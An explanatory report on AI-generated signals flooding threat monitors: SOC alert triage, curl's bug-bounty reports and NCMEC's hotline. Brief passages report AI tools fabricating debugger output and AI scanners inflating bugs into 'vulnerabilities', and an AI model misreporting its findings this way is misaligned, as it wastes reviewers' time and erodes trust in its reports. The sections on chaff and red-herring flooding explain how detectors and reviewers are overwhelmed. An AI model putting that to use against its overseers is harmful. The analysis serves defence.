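# Threat-monitoring systems flooded with AI-generated signals, and the feedback loops that follow

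## How monitoring systems turn signals into alerts, and what cheap fakes change

A threat-monitoring system gathers observations about the world and picks out the few that may point to an attack, a crime or some other danger. Companies run such systems on their computer networks, and child-protection agencies run them as hotlines. Journalists and military analysts do similar work, called open-source intelligence (OSINT), with publicly available material such as satellite photographs and social media posts. In all these settings, a signal is any observation that the system treats as evidence of a threat, such as a log entry, a written report, an image or a message.

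Until recently, many signals took effort to produce. A person usually had to read a program's code to report a security flaw in it, and needed skill and a few hours to fake a photograph of a bombed airfield. Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, has removed much of that effort. Monitors now receive synthetic signals in bulk, which come from software and not from the event they appear to show. In 2025 and 2026, these signals reached police departments, volunteer programmers, a national child-abuse hotline and analysts following a war, and not all of the senders meant to deceive anyone. When the people who run a monitor respond, for example by closing a reporting channel or trusting a source less, they create a feedback loop, because their response changes which signals arrive next or how reviewers judge them.

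### From signal to action

On a company's network, sensors record logins, file transfers and outside connections. Software then scores each event by how suspicious it looks. Operators set a threshold, and any event that scores above it becomes an alert for a person or another program to examine. The first step, called triage, separates alerts to investigate from alerts to close. An analyst then checks the records surrounding each alert kept for investigation and decides whether the threat is real. If it is, someone locks the account or disconnects the machine.

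Other monitors follow the same steps less visibly. At a hotline, the person who reads a report may score it in their head, and an OSINT analyst may collect, score and triage signals in a single evening of scrolling.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) splits this chain in two. Upstream tools turn raw records into alerts, and downstream steps select the alerts that deserve an analyst's attention. Large companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited in the survey, and they can handle that volume by adding computers. The monitor's review capacity is the number of alerts its staff can properly examine in a given time. It grows mainly through hiring and is usually the scarcest resource in the chain.

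### The base-rate problem

Real threats are rare. When their share of all events, called the base rate, is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. This follows from Bayes' theorem, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

Axelsson starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so numerous that the 1% of them who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

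Now give the same rates to a monitor that takes in 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are real threats. Its detection rate, the share of real threats that it flags, is 99%, so it raises 99 true alerts. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, is 1%, and 1% of the 999,900 harmless events comes to 9,999 false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats, is therefore 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

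precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is tiny, the term containing *f* dominates the denominator. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one true alert a day in this example. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% makes precision about nine times better. Hence Axelsson's conclusion that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. (Raising the threshold does lower that rate, though at the price of missing more real threats.)

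The term "false positive" causes confusion here. People who work through alerts sometimes say that 99% of them are "false positives", which describes the detector's precision. The same detector's false-positive rate is 1%. Both figures are correct, so a vendor and a customer who quote different ones may wrongly think they disagree.

Axelsson's scenario was a small site with a few dozen users that produced a million log records a day and had perhaps two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson compared had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

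Those detectors are long obsolete, but the skew remains. Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent field measurement at one large operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. One site cannot represent all of them, but its rate is a hundredth of the 1% precision in the worked example.

### What a flood does to the numbers

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example can examine 2,000 alerts a day and pick them at random. They will find about 20 of the 100 real threats. The other 80 or so will get through, one because the detector missed it and the rest because nobody read the alerts.

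Then 50,000 synthetic events arrive, and 60% of them trigger the detector. That rate is far higher than the 1% for ordinary harmless events because synthetic signals tend to look like threats, even when no one designed them to.

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a day | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Real threats | 100 | 100 |
| True alerts | 99 | 99 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 39,999 |
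| Precision | 0.98% | 0.25% |
| Real threats found in 2,000 reviews | about 20 | about 5 |

Traffic has risen by 5% and the number of threats found has fallen by three quarters. An increase a third of that size, about 17,000 synthetic events, would still halve the number of threats found. To get back to finding 20 threats a day by hiring alone, the monitor would need nearly four times as many reviewers.

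Random picking is a pessimistic assumption, since triage is meant to do better. If triage closes nine in ten of the ordinary false alerts and never closes a true one, about 1,100 alerts remain before the flood. The reviewers read them all and find all 99 flagged threats. After the flood, if the synthetic alerts pass triage as easily as real ones do, the queue holds about 31,000 alerts and the reviewers find about 6 threats. If triage closes nine in ten of the synthetic alerts as well, they find about 48. Good triage helps a great deal, but only to the extent that it can distinguish synthetic alerts from real threats, and its record on ordinary false alerts is a poor guide to whether it can.

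Reviewers probably don't treat the two-thousandth alert as carefully as the first, although the arithmetic assumes they do. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and care among people who handle many alerts, most of them false. Axelsson found no experiments on it among network-security staff, so he relied on research on power stations, mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Later evidence in Ndichu and colleagues comes partly from analysts' own reports that their judgement gets worse under a steady run of false positives. Analysts also cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or by skimming for those the software marks as severe, which creates blind spots that a capable attacker can use. Axelsson cites advice from as early as 1948 that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm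 during working hours, when false alarms have already made the guards lax.

### Making a signal and checking it

Flooding a monitoring system works because faking signals takes far less effort than checking them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), an analysis of how synthetic media affect trust, describes a collapse in the cost of producing fakes. Work that once required video editing, voice acting or practised deception now takes a prompt, a template or a ready-made service, so more people can do it. The paper also points out that they can keep trying until the result looks right, which means that easily made fakes need not be crude.

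Suppose a synthetic event costs one cent to make, and a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each alert. These figures are invented but plausible. The 50,000 events in the example would then cost their sender $500, while reviewing the 30,000 alerts they set off would take 5,000 hours and cost $150,000. Even at a dollar per event, the sender would spend only a third of what the review would cost.

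AI also reduces the work of checking, which could narrow the gap. Programs can already close obvious false alerts, rank the rest and summarise an incident for the analyst. But Ndichu and colleagues found few such systems with evidence from working operations centres, and persistent gaps in research on how well they withstand an adversary. Some checks also happen away from the computer, such as telephoning the school or waiting for the next satellite to pass over.

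When signals become easier to fake, the number of alerts rises and each one becomes weaker evidence. A signal that is hard to fake carries information even before anyone checks it. An alert counts as evidence to the extent that real threats trigger it more often than harmless events do. Before the flood in the example, a real threat was 99 times as likely as a harmless event to trip the detector (99% against 1%). Afterwards, 3.8% of harmless events trip it, because they now include the synthetic ones, and the ratio drops to 26. The detector hasn't changed, but the false-positive rate on its data sheet applied to conditions in which few people faked threats.

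The economist Michael Spence gave the classic account of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. A signal can separate good candidates from bad ones if it is easier for the good ones to send. All candidates could improve their chances by working harder on the signal, but only the able ones find it worth the effort. Threat reports work in a somewhat similar way. Someone who has found a flaw in a program already has the crash log and the steps that led to it, while someone who hasn't must invent convincing ones.

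Hiring provides good evidence that easily generated text can make a signal of effort unreliable. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. It used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job advertised, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, more tailored applications reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers favored these applications. Tailoring an application one standard deviation more improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Once language models had spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among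 those hired. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. They had little other information about ability, because ratings and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of its variation. The simulation is an extreme case, and job applications are at best loosely similar to threat reports. In one respect, though, the comparison understates the harm to monitoring. Employers in the simulation were about as well off as before because they paid weaker hires lower wages, but nothing similar offsets the harm when a hotline misses a real case.

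In theory, signals can stay informative even when fakes are cheap. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn who is able. But the weaker workers' purchases raise the standard that the strongest must meet, and unless AI is very cheap, the strongest work harder than they did before. Once workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, the signal no longer depends on effort.

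If the first of those results carries over to threat reports, honest reporters must supply more proof than before to distinguish their reports from fakes. Measured losses of information also vary. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an estimate that the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback weakened by half after an AI writing tool arrived, while employers gave more weight to work histories. That is a serious loss, but readers can still get some useful information from the letters.

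### Three kinds of flood

The senders' motives barely change what a reviewer sees in the queue, but they determine what might stop the flood.

In decoy flooding, someone deliberately sends false signals to use up review capacity or hide a real attack. The tactic is also called chaff, the American code name for the modern form of the foil strips that British aircrews called Window in the Second World War, as the RAF Museum's *Window Bundle* explains. A bundle weighing under two ounces returned the radar echo of a bomber, and when the Royal Air Force first dropped it, over Hamburg in July 1943, its losses fell to a small fraction of those on earlier raids, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), a US government history. Roughly 4,000 German engineers eventually worked on countering foil and jamming, about ten times the number of trained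 Americans working on countermeasures. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems now lists the computing version as *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*.

Other senders want something from the recipient, such as a reward for finding a bug, a publication fee or a reputation. They want their reports accepted, and the reviewer's lost time is a side effect they may never think about. The fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which Cetemen and Ozdenoren mention in passing, temporarily stopped taking submissions in 2023 because it was flooded with machine-written stories. The people submitting them presumably wanted to be published and had nothing to gain from the magazine closing submissions.

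By-products of automated detection involve no deception. One organisation's software files a report on every match it finds and sends the reports to another organisation, which has to read them. A report can correctly record a match and still take up a reviewer's time without giving the details needed to act on it. In the arithmetic above, an alert that leads nowhere does as much damage as a deliberate fake.

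A remedy for one kind of flood can therefore be useless against another. A deposit of a few dollars per report would probably discourage people who send hundreds in the hope of one reward, but an attacker who wants to waste 5,000 hours of a rival's time might consider the deposit cheap. If the flood is a by-product of someone's scanner, the quickest fix may be to call the people who run it. A single queue can also contain signals sent for different reasons, and the recipient often has to guess those reasons from the signals alone.

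### Flooding and evasion

Research on attacking detectors has mostly concerned a different problem, evasion, in which the attacker tries not to be flagged. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) distinguishes mimicry attacks from "red herring" attacks. In a mimicry attack, the attacker alters malicious data to resemble innocent data, so the detector misses the threat. In a red herring attack, the attacker sends junk that causes false alarms, which makes the system less usable for the people operating it.

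In the worked example, testing the detector would reveal disguised attacks but not a flood. Suppose there is no flood, but attackers disguise their work well enough that the detector flags only half of it. True alerts drop to about 50, and the reviewers, still picking at random, find about 10 threats. An engineer who runs known attacks through the detector will see that the detection rate has fallen and can start repairing the detector. After the flood, the reviewers find only 5 threats, yet the same engineer would measure a detection rate of 99% and conclude that nothing was wrong.

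The damage from a flood appears later, when analysts review the alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which no analyst has reached a decision, and in the example it rises from 80% to 95%. An attacker who can fill the queue like this has less need to fool the detector. The software will almost certainly flag the real attack, but analysts can review only 2,000 of the 40,098 alerts that day, so the chance that anyone opens that alert the same day is about one in twenty.

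## The curl project's invented, then genuine, vulnerability reports

In 2025, people hoping for a reward sent the curl project a growing number of security reports that AI tools had made up. By autumn 2026, most of the reports were accurate, but the project was in more trouble than before because it received far more reports than its maintainers could examine.

curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg started it almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain copies, perhaps thirty billion in total, so a serious flaw in its roughly 176,000 lines of code could affect almost anyone who uses a computer.

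### What happens to a report

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. The software's owner pays if it agrees that the flaw is real. curl's bounty began in 2019 on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for many organisations. Awards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM software conference. By July 2025 the bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

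Each report went to a security team of seven experienced maintainers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes their routine. On average, someone replied within an hour. Several members then investigated whether the problem was real, running any code the reporter had supplied and asking questions about it. This took hours to days. Most reports ended there, either closed or moved to the public list of ordinary bugs. When the team confirmed a vulnerability, it agreed on a severity with the reporter (low, medium, high or critical), wrote a fix, and published an advisory under a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared international catalogue.

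Stenberg (2025) estimates in *Death by a thousand slops* that a report usually occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others might have three hours a week for it, and one bad report could use up all three hours.

### Invented reports and failed remedies

The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from about one in six before AI tools became common to about one in twenty in the first half of 2025. Stenberg classed about 20% of that period's reports as "AI slop", meaning junk that a language model had evidently written, and suspected AI in many of the other bad ones. Reports still averaged only two a week, although eight came in a single week in July.

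In May 2025, one reporter claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included setup instructions, demonstration code and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. But the function that had supposedly failed did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fabricated. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that the report had wasted "far too much time".

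The curl team couldn't quickly expose invented vulnerabilities by asking questions either. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that the people submitting them pasted the team's questions into a chatbot and pasted the answers back (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026).

More careful users were already getting useful results from the same technology. By mid-October 2025, the maintainers had worked through 809 possible problems from two AI scanning tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of October 17. In his December 13 letter, Stenberg wrote that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. curl was still paying bounties at the time.

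Brockmeier recounts that Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He added a box to the submission form for reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day, and HackerOne's reputation scores had the same weakness. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

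In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but after considerable work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. It had already received twenty reports that year. The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January and moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying the aim was to "remove the incentive for people to submit crap".

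### The sender's incentive

Someone who cares only about money will submit a report when

*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the report earns a payment, *B* is the bounty and *c* is the cost of producing the report. HackerOne's average bounty was $1,090 in the annual figures that Expert Insights reported in *HackerOne*, so $1,000 is a reasonable value for *B*. If *p* is 1%, a report is worth $10 on average to its sender.

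Suppose inventing a plausible report by hand takes four hours, and the sender could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. The report then costs $80 to produce, which is more than its expected payout of $10. With a chatbot, it takes a few minutes and costs perhaps $1, leaving an expected profit of $9. A hundred such reports would earn the sender about $900 and take curl's security team 150 to 1,200 hours, at 1.5 to 12 hours each.

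A refundable deposit changes the sum. The sender pays *D* with each report and gets it back only if the report is valid, so submitting pays when

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *D* > *c*

With a $1,000 bounty, any deposit above about $9 removes the profit for the sender with a 1% chance of being right and a $1 cost. A $100 deposit turns that profit into an expected loss of $90 per report. A researcher with an 80% chance of being right expects to forfeit $20 on average, against an expected bounty of $800. At a cost of $1 per report, the $100 deposit raises the break-even value of *p* from 0.1% to about 9%.

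At least one platform requires deposits. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* says that some bounties require researchers to keep a minimum balance in their account, such as $100, partly to deter AI-generated reports. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 and expected it to slow bad reporters significantly. But it seemed hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had the means to collect it. A fee also lets scammers set up bounty programmes just to keep people's deposits. This problem comes up in the discussion of Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, where one reader suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity.

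The formula assumes that senders know their own chances, and many apparently didn't. Stenberg thought many sincerely believed they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them. A person who wrongly puts *p* at 50% would pay a $100 deposit, expecting to come out about $450 ahead. They would probably reconsider after losing it a few times. Without a deposit, a sender whose report is rejected loses no money and learns much less.

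Senders may also want things other than money, such as public credit for a CVE. If a report takes almost no effort to produce, a small reward like this is enough to motivate them. A member of the FOSDEM audience told Stenberg that their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Stenberg had warned in July 2025 that removing the bounty might not stop the reports.

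### The reports get better and multiply

On 4 February, after discouraging early results, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Three weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially", though perhaps partly because reporters hadn't yet found the new address. GitHub lacked features the team needed, including a way to publish invalid reports and label them as invalid. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments.

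The reports improved after the move. In April, Stenberg (2026) announced in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. About 15–16% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, matching or slightly exceeding the 2024 level, and a larger share of the others described real bugs. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI help, and they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

| Period | Reports arriving at curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
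|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about half the 2025 rate | about 15% |
| 2025 | two to four a week | about 5% |
| One burst in January 2026 | seven in 16 hours | none |
| April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | more than one a day | – |
| First week of August 2026 | seven | one |
| Late October 2026 | about ten a day | – |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | five (11%) |

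By late May, halfway through the release cycle, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost every working day on the reports and worrying about the rest of the team. Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about the hours for the first time.

The maintainers then closed the channel for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. People had time for new features again, and only one reporter tried to get around the closure, by private email. The team expected a backlog when the channel reopened in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, according to the *Daniel's week* letter of August 8, 2026. It isn't clear what happened to the flaws that people would have reported in July.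 Other security teams Stenberg served on saw no slowdown that month.

The relief didn't last. On 15 September, someone reported a flaw serious enough for the team to bring the next release forward by two weeks. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. In October, about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days after it. The *Daniel's week* letter of 24 October 2026 counted 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities.

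This surge led the team to stop handling every report privately. Since 26 October it has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, and it keeps only high and critical ones confidential. Stenberg gives the reasoning in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent years' submissions as less than high, and if these are public, outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read them too, which gives them somewhat more time to exploit each flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepted that risk for minor flaws and conceded that each report would take as much work as before. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, he explains that each public report carries a label showing whether it still needs a verdict, and that anyone can dispute the verdict.

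### Forty-five claims from one scanner

The new policy was soon tested by a large batch of reports. In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI to scan important open-source code. On 5 November an automated email disclosed 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

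Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) reported the maintainers' verdict in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs with no significant security consequence, and three weren't bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the reported weakness.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, as the email had called them. Among ordinary reports earlier in 2026, about 43% were bugs but not vulnerabilities. The 11% isn't strictly comparable with April's 15–16%, because the team had since raised its bar for calling a flaw a vulnerability. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability, and wondered whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

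The serious flaw reported in September is a strong argument for continuing to read AI-generated reports, because the team would have missed it if it had been ignoring them. An Anthropic employee using the same scanner reported the flaw. In rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

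### Did ending the payments work?

The invented reports disappeared within weeks of curl ending payments for reports, but other changes could also explain this. curl changed its reporting platform on the same day, then changed back a month later, and AI tools were improving. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the surge of AI-driven reports on HackerOne to February 2026, when more advanced models came out. Lee, a vice-president at HackerOne, calls January 2026 part of a "human-only submission era", which is hard to reconcile with the invented reports that curl had been receiving through HackerOne for at least a year. February is better read as the start of the steep rise in AI-driven reports.

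Better tools can explain why curl received more reports than ever, and good ones, after it stopped paying for them. Removing the reward should have reduced the number. When Stenberg asked other open-source projects in April, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same change. His informal poll probably attracted people with something to complain about, but the projects can hardly all have cancelled a bounty that winter.

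Some organisations that kept paying for reports still received many poor ones. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, citing a massive increase in poor reports. In August, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026). Over the same period, curl, which paid nothing, had almost no invented reports. The paying programmes should also have improved if better models were enough to end invented reports everywhere.

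HackerOne's figures support the opposite conclusion. In April, HackerOne (2026) announced that submissions had risen 76% in a year, reaching a record in March, while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. By November, Lee reported that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, although bounties were still offered and third-quarter volume was 130% higher than a year earlier. The improvement can't be attributed to better models alone, because HackerOne had meanwhile begun checking the identity of anyone submitting to a bounty programme and using software agents to close clear-cut junk and duplicates.

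Better tools probably account for most of the good reports, and ending payments probably kept away some of the bad ones that paying programmes were still getting. curl could learn more by bringing the bounty back for a few months, but its maintainers have little reason to do so.

For every 1,000 submissions in the earlier year, about 250 would have been valid and 750 not. After the 76% rise, there would have been 1,760, with about 440 valid and 1,320 not. Articles about a wave of slop were right that staff had far more junk to clear, but many gave little attention to the extra 190 real flaws. HackerOne published its figures while launching a product for handling the surge, so it had a reason to stress both the volume and the value of the reports. Its payments rose 26% in the first half of 2026, the company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview for Zorz (2026), *What human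 hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. That gives its figures some support, because customers are unlikely to pay for reports they consider worthless.

Sprague also expected routine findings to earn less because automated tools make them easy to find, which means a smaller *B* in the formula. Lower bounties may discourage some senders, but a tool that raises *p* from 1% to 15% makes each report fifteen times as valuable to its sender at the same bounty. Reporters have taken up such tools. Wordfence, a security company that pays bounties for flaws in software for WordPress websites, began asking researchers about their use of AI in late November 2025. AI was involved in 16% of reports in the first full week of answers and about 66% by April, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

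### Proof that a reviewer can run

A more direct defence against invented reports is to ask for a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw on the reviewer's own machine. The fake HTTP/3 report contained a crash transcript, which a chatbot can make up. With a reproducer, a maintainer can often check within minutes whether curl really crashes. Stenberg advises reporters to always include one, because the team needs it anyway to test the fix. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub, which runs its own bug bounty, describes a sharp rise in reports that lack such proof or show no real security impact.

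Unlike the costly signals in the first section, a reproducer is good evidence even if it is easy to make, because running it doesn't make a false claim about the code true. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job and now takes "just a prompt or two". Reviewers still have to check what the script does. A commenter on Cohen's post who had seen judges work through hundreds of entries in a security contest warned that people who don't read their AI-written report won't read their AI-written proof either. Some of those proofs only simulated the software in a separate program, which made them hard to follow and to refute.

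Running a script also doesn't show whether the bug matters, which takes the longest to determine. The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with reproducers, and 36 of them were real bugs that the team did not consider vulnerabilities. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, in May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent hours on them and agreed with one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions. To settle such cases, reviewers had to know how people use curl. Stenberg complained in October that AI tools often find sequences of options that no real application would use.

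### More true reports than anyone can read

curl's workload can be estimated from Stenberg's own figures. Two reports a week, at 1.5 to 12 hours each, took the team between 3 and 24 hours a week in 2025. At one a day, the range is roughly 10 to 84 hours. At ten a day it is 105 to 840. If Stenberg gives 50 hours a week and six colleagues give three hours each, the team has 68. It could cope with the flood of invented reports, unpleasant as that was, and it was near its limit by May. During October's surge it could not have kept up even if every report had taken the minimum time.

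The estimate is rough, since the surge lasted days, not months, and some maintainers surely worked more than three hours. But it probably understates the load, because the times come from 2025, when most reports were bad. Good reports take longer, as Stenberg (2026) noted in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. A team can close an invented report once it finds that the function doesn't exist. For an accurate one, it has to assess the flaw, find the change that introduced it, fix it and write an advisory. Several people also run similar tools on the same code and report the same flaw, so the team spends some of its time recognising correct reports as duplicates.

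The precision of curl's reports had recovered by April, but precision doesn't measure reviewers' workload, because true reports also take work. In the first section's example, false alerts crowded out real ones. At curl, reports of minor real flaws can crowd out reports of serious ones, although the team confirmed September's dangerous flaw within hours. Apple's queue may have fared worse. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, reported that the flood of reports there had hidden a serious flaw in macOS.

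Curl cannot easily discard reports that are true but trivial, because the CVE system lets reporters appeal. If curl refuses a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else may assign one. In February 2026 a reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, over a bug that curl had already fixed and that could be triggered only by a web address no ordinary user would type. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times before agreeing with it in June. Granting a number takes curl little time, but security teams around the world then have to check their systems and install an update. Stenberg has responded by raising the threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

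Fixing the flaws also brings in more reports. Stenberg wrote in October that whenever curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers feed the fixes to their AI models and look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. Some of what they find is real and becomes the next set of reports. Working in public is partly meant to get those researchers to examine each fix before the release, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

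## The US child-abuse hotline and Amazon's million automated reports

In 2025, the US national hotline for child sexual exploitation received about 1.1 million reports that Amazon's software had filed while scanning data for AI training. The reports contained nothing the hotline's staff could check, whereas curl's maintainers could at least ask for a script and run it when they doubted a report. Amazon later concluded that 99.6% of its reports were mistakes. It had not been trying to deceive anyone, but for half a year journalists and lawmakers took the reports as evidence of a wave of AI-generated abuse images.

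### How a report reaches the police

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit with duties assigned by Congress, has run the hotline, called the CyberTipline, since 1998. The public can use it, but companies filed more than 99% of the 21.3 million reports it received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters.

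Federal law requires an online platform to report once it has actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM), child sex trafficking or the online enticement of a child. In *Testimony of Lauren Coffren*, Coffren (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee on NCMEC's behalf that platforms don't have to look for such offences, file promptly or give substantive details. Searching is left voluntary for a constitutional reason. If the government forced companies to search, courts could treat them as its agents and throw out the evidence they found, a problem that the technology blog Techdirt described in 2024.

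A useful report identifies the account, includes the file and gives some clue to location, such as an internet address. NCMEC's software recognises files that staff have already labelled, so people don't have to view them again. Staff label new files and try to work out where the offence took place. If a report contains enough information, NCMEC refers it to the police force best placed to act. In the United States that is often an Internet Crimes Against Children task force, but 77% of reports concern uploads from other countries. NCMEC classes a report as "informational" if it contains too little to act on or concerns an image already reported many times.

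Speed matters for a small minority of reports. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

### Why companies report too much

The REPORT Act of 2024 added enticement and trafficking to the offences that companies must report. It also raised the maximum fines for knowingly and willfully failing to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). Grassley (2026), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, noted in a letter to NCMEC that no legal rule sets out what a report must contain.

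Suppose a company's software flags a million files, and a reviewer paid $30 an hour needs one minute for each. Reviewing them all would cost the company $500,000. Reporting them all automatically costs almost nothing and protects the company if one turns out to be real abuse material. The hotline and the police then have to sort them. It is doubtful that an unreviewed match amounts to "actual knowledge", so the law may not require most of these reports, but a cautious company has little reason to risk withholding them.

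According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Stanford researchers had predicted that platforms would over-report out of caution. Chatbot makers weigh similar risks when deciding whether to refer violent users to the police.

### Matching against known images

Before training its AI models, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web and compared them with a database of known abuse material. These comparisons use hashes, short codes computed from files. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it misses edited copies. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes. The software counts the places where two codes differ and declares a match if the count is within a set limit. A loose limit catches more edited copies but also flags more unrelated pictures whose codes happen to be close.

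To see how quickly false matches can multiply, suppose each code has 64 binary digits, and the codes of unrelated pictures agree or differ at each place like coin flips. The probability that two unrelated codes differ in at most *t* places is

P(*t*) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2^64

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of 64. Now compare a billion harmless pictures with 12.1 million known codes, the number on the list that NCMEC shares with companies. If the limit is 4 places, chance alone produces about 450 false matches. If the limit is 8, it produces about 3.4 million. Real pictures are less random than coin flips, and Amazon may have used a different kind of code and a different list, so the example shows only how sensitive the result can be to the limit.

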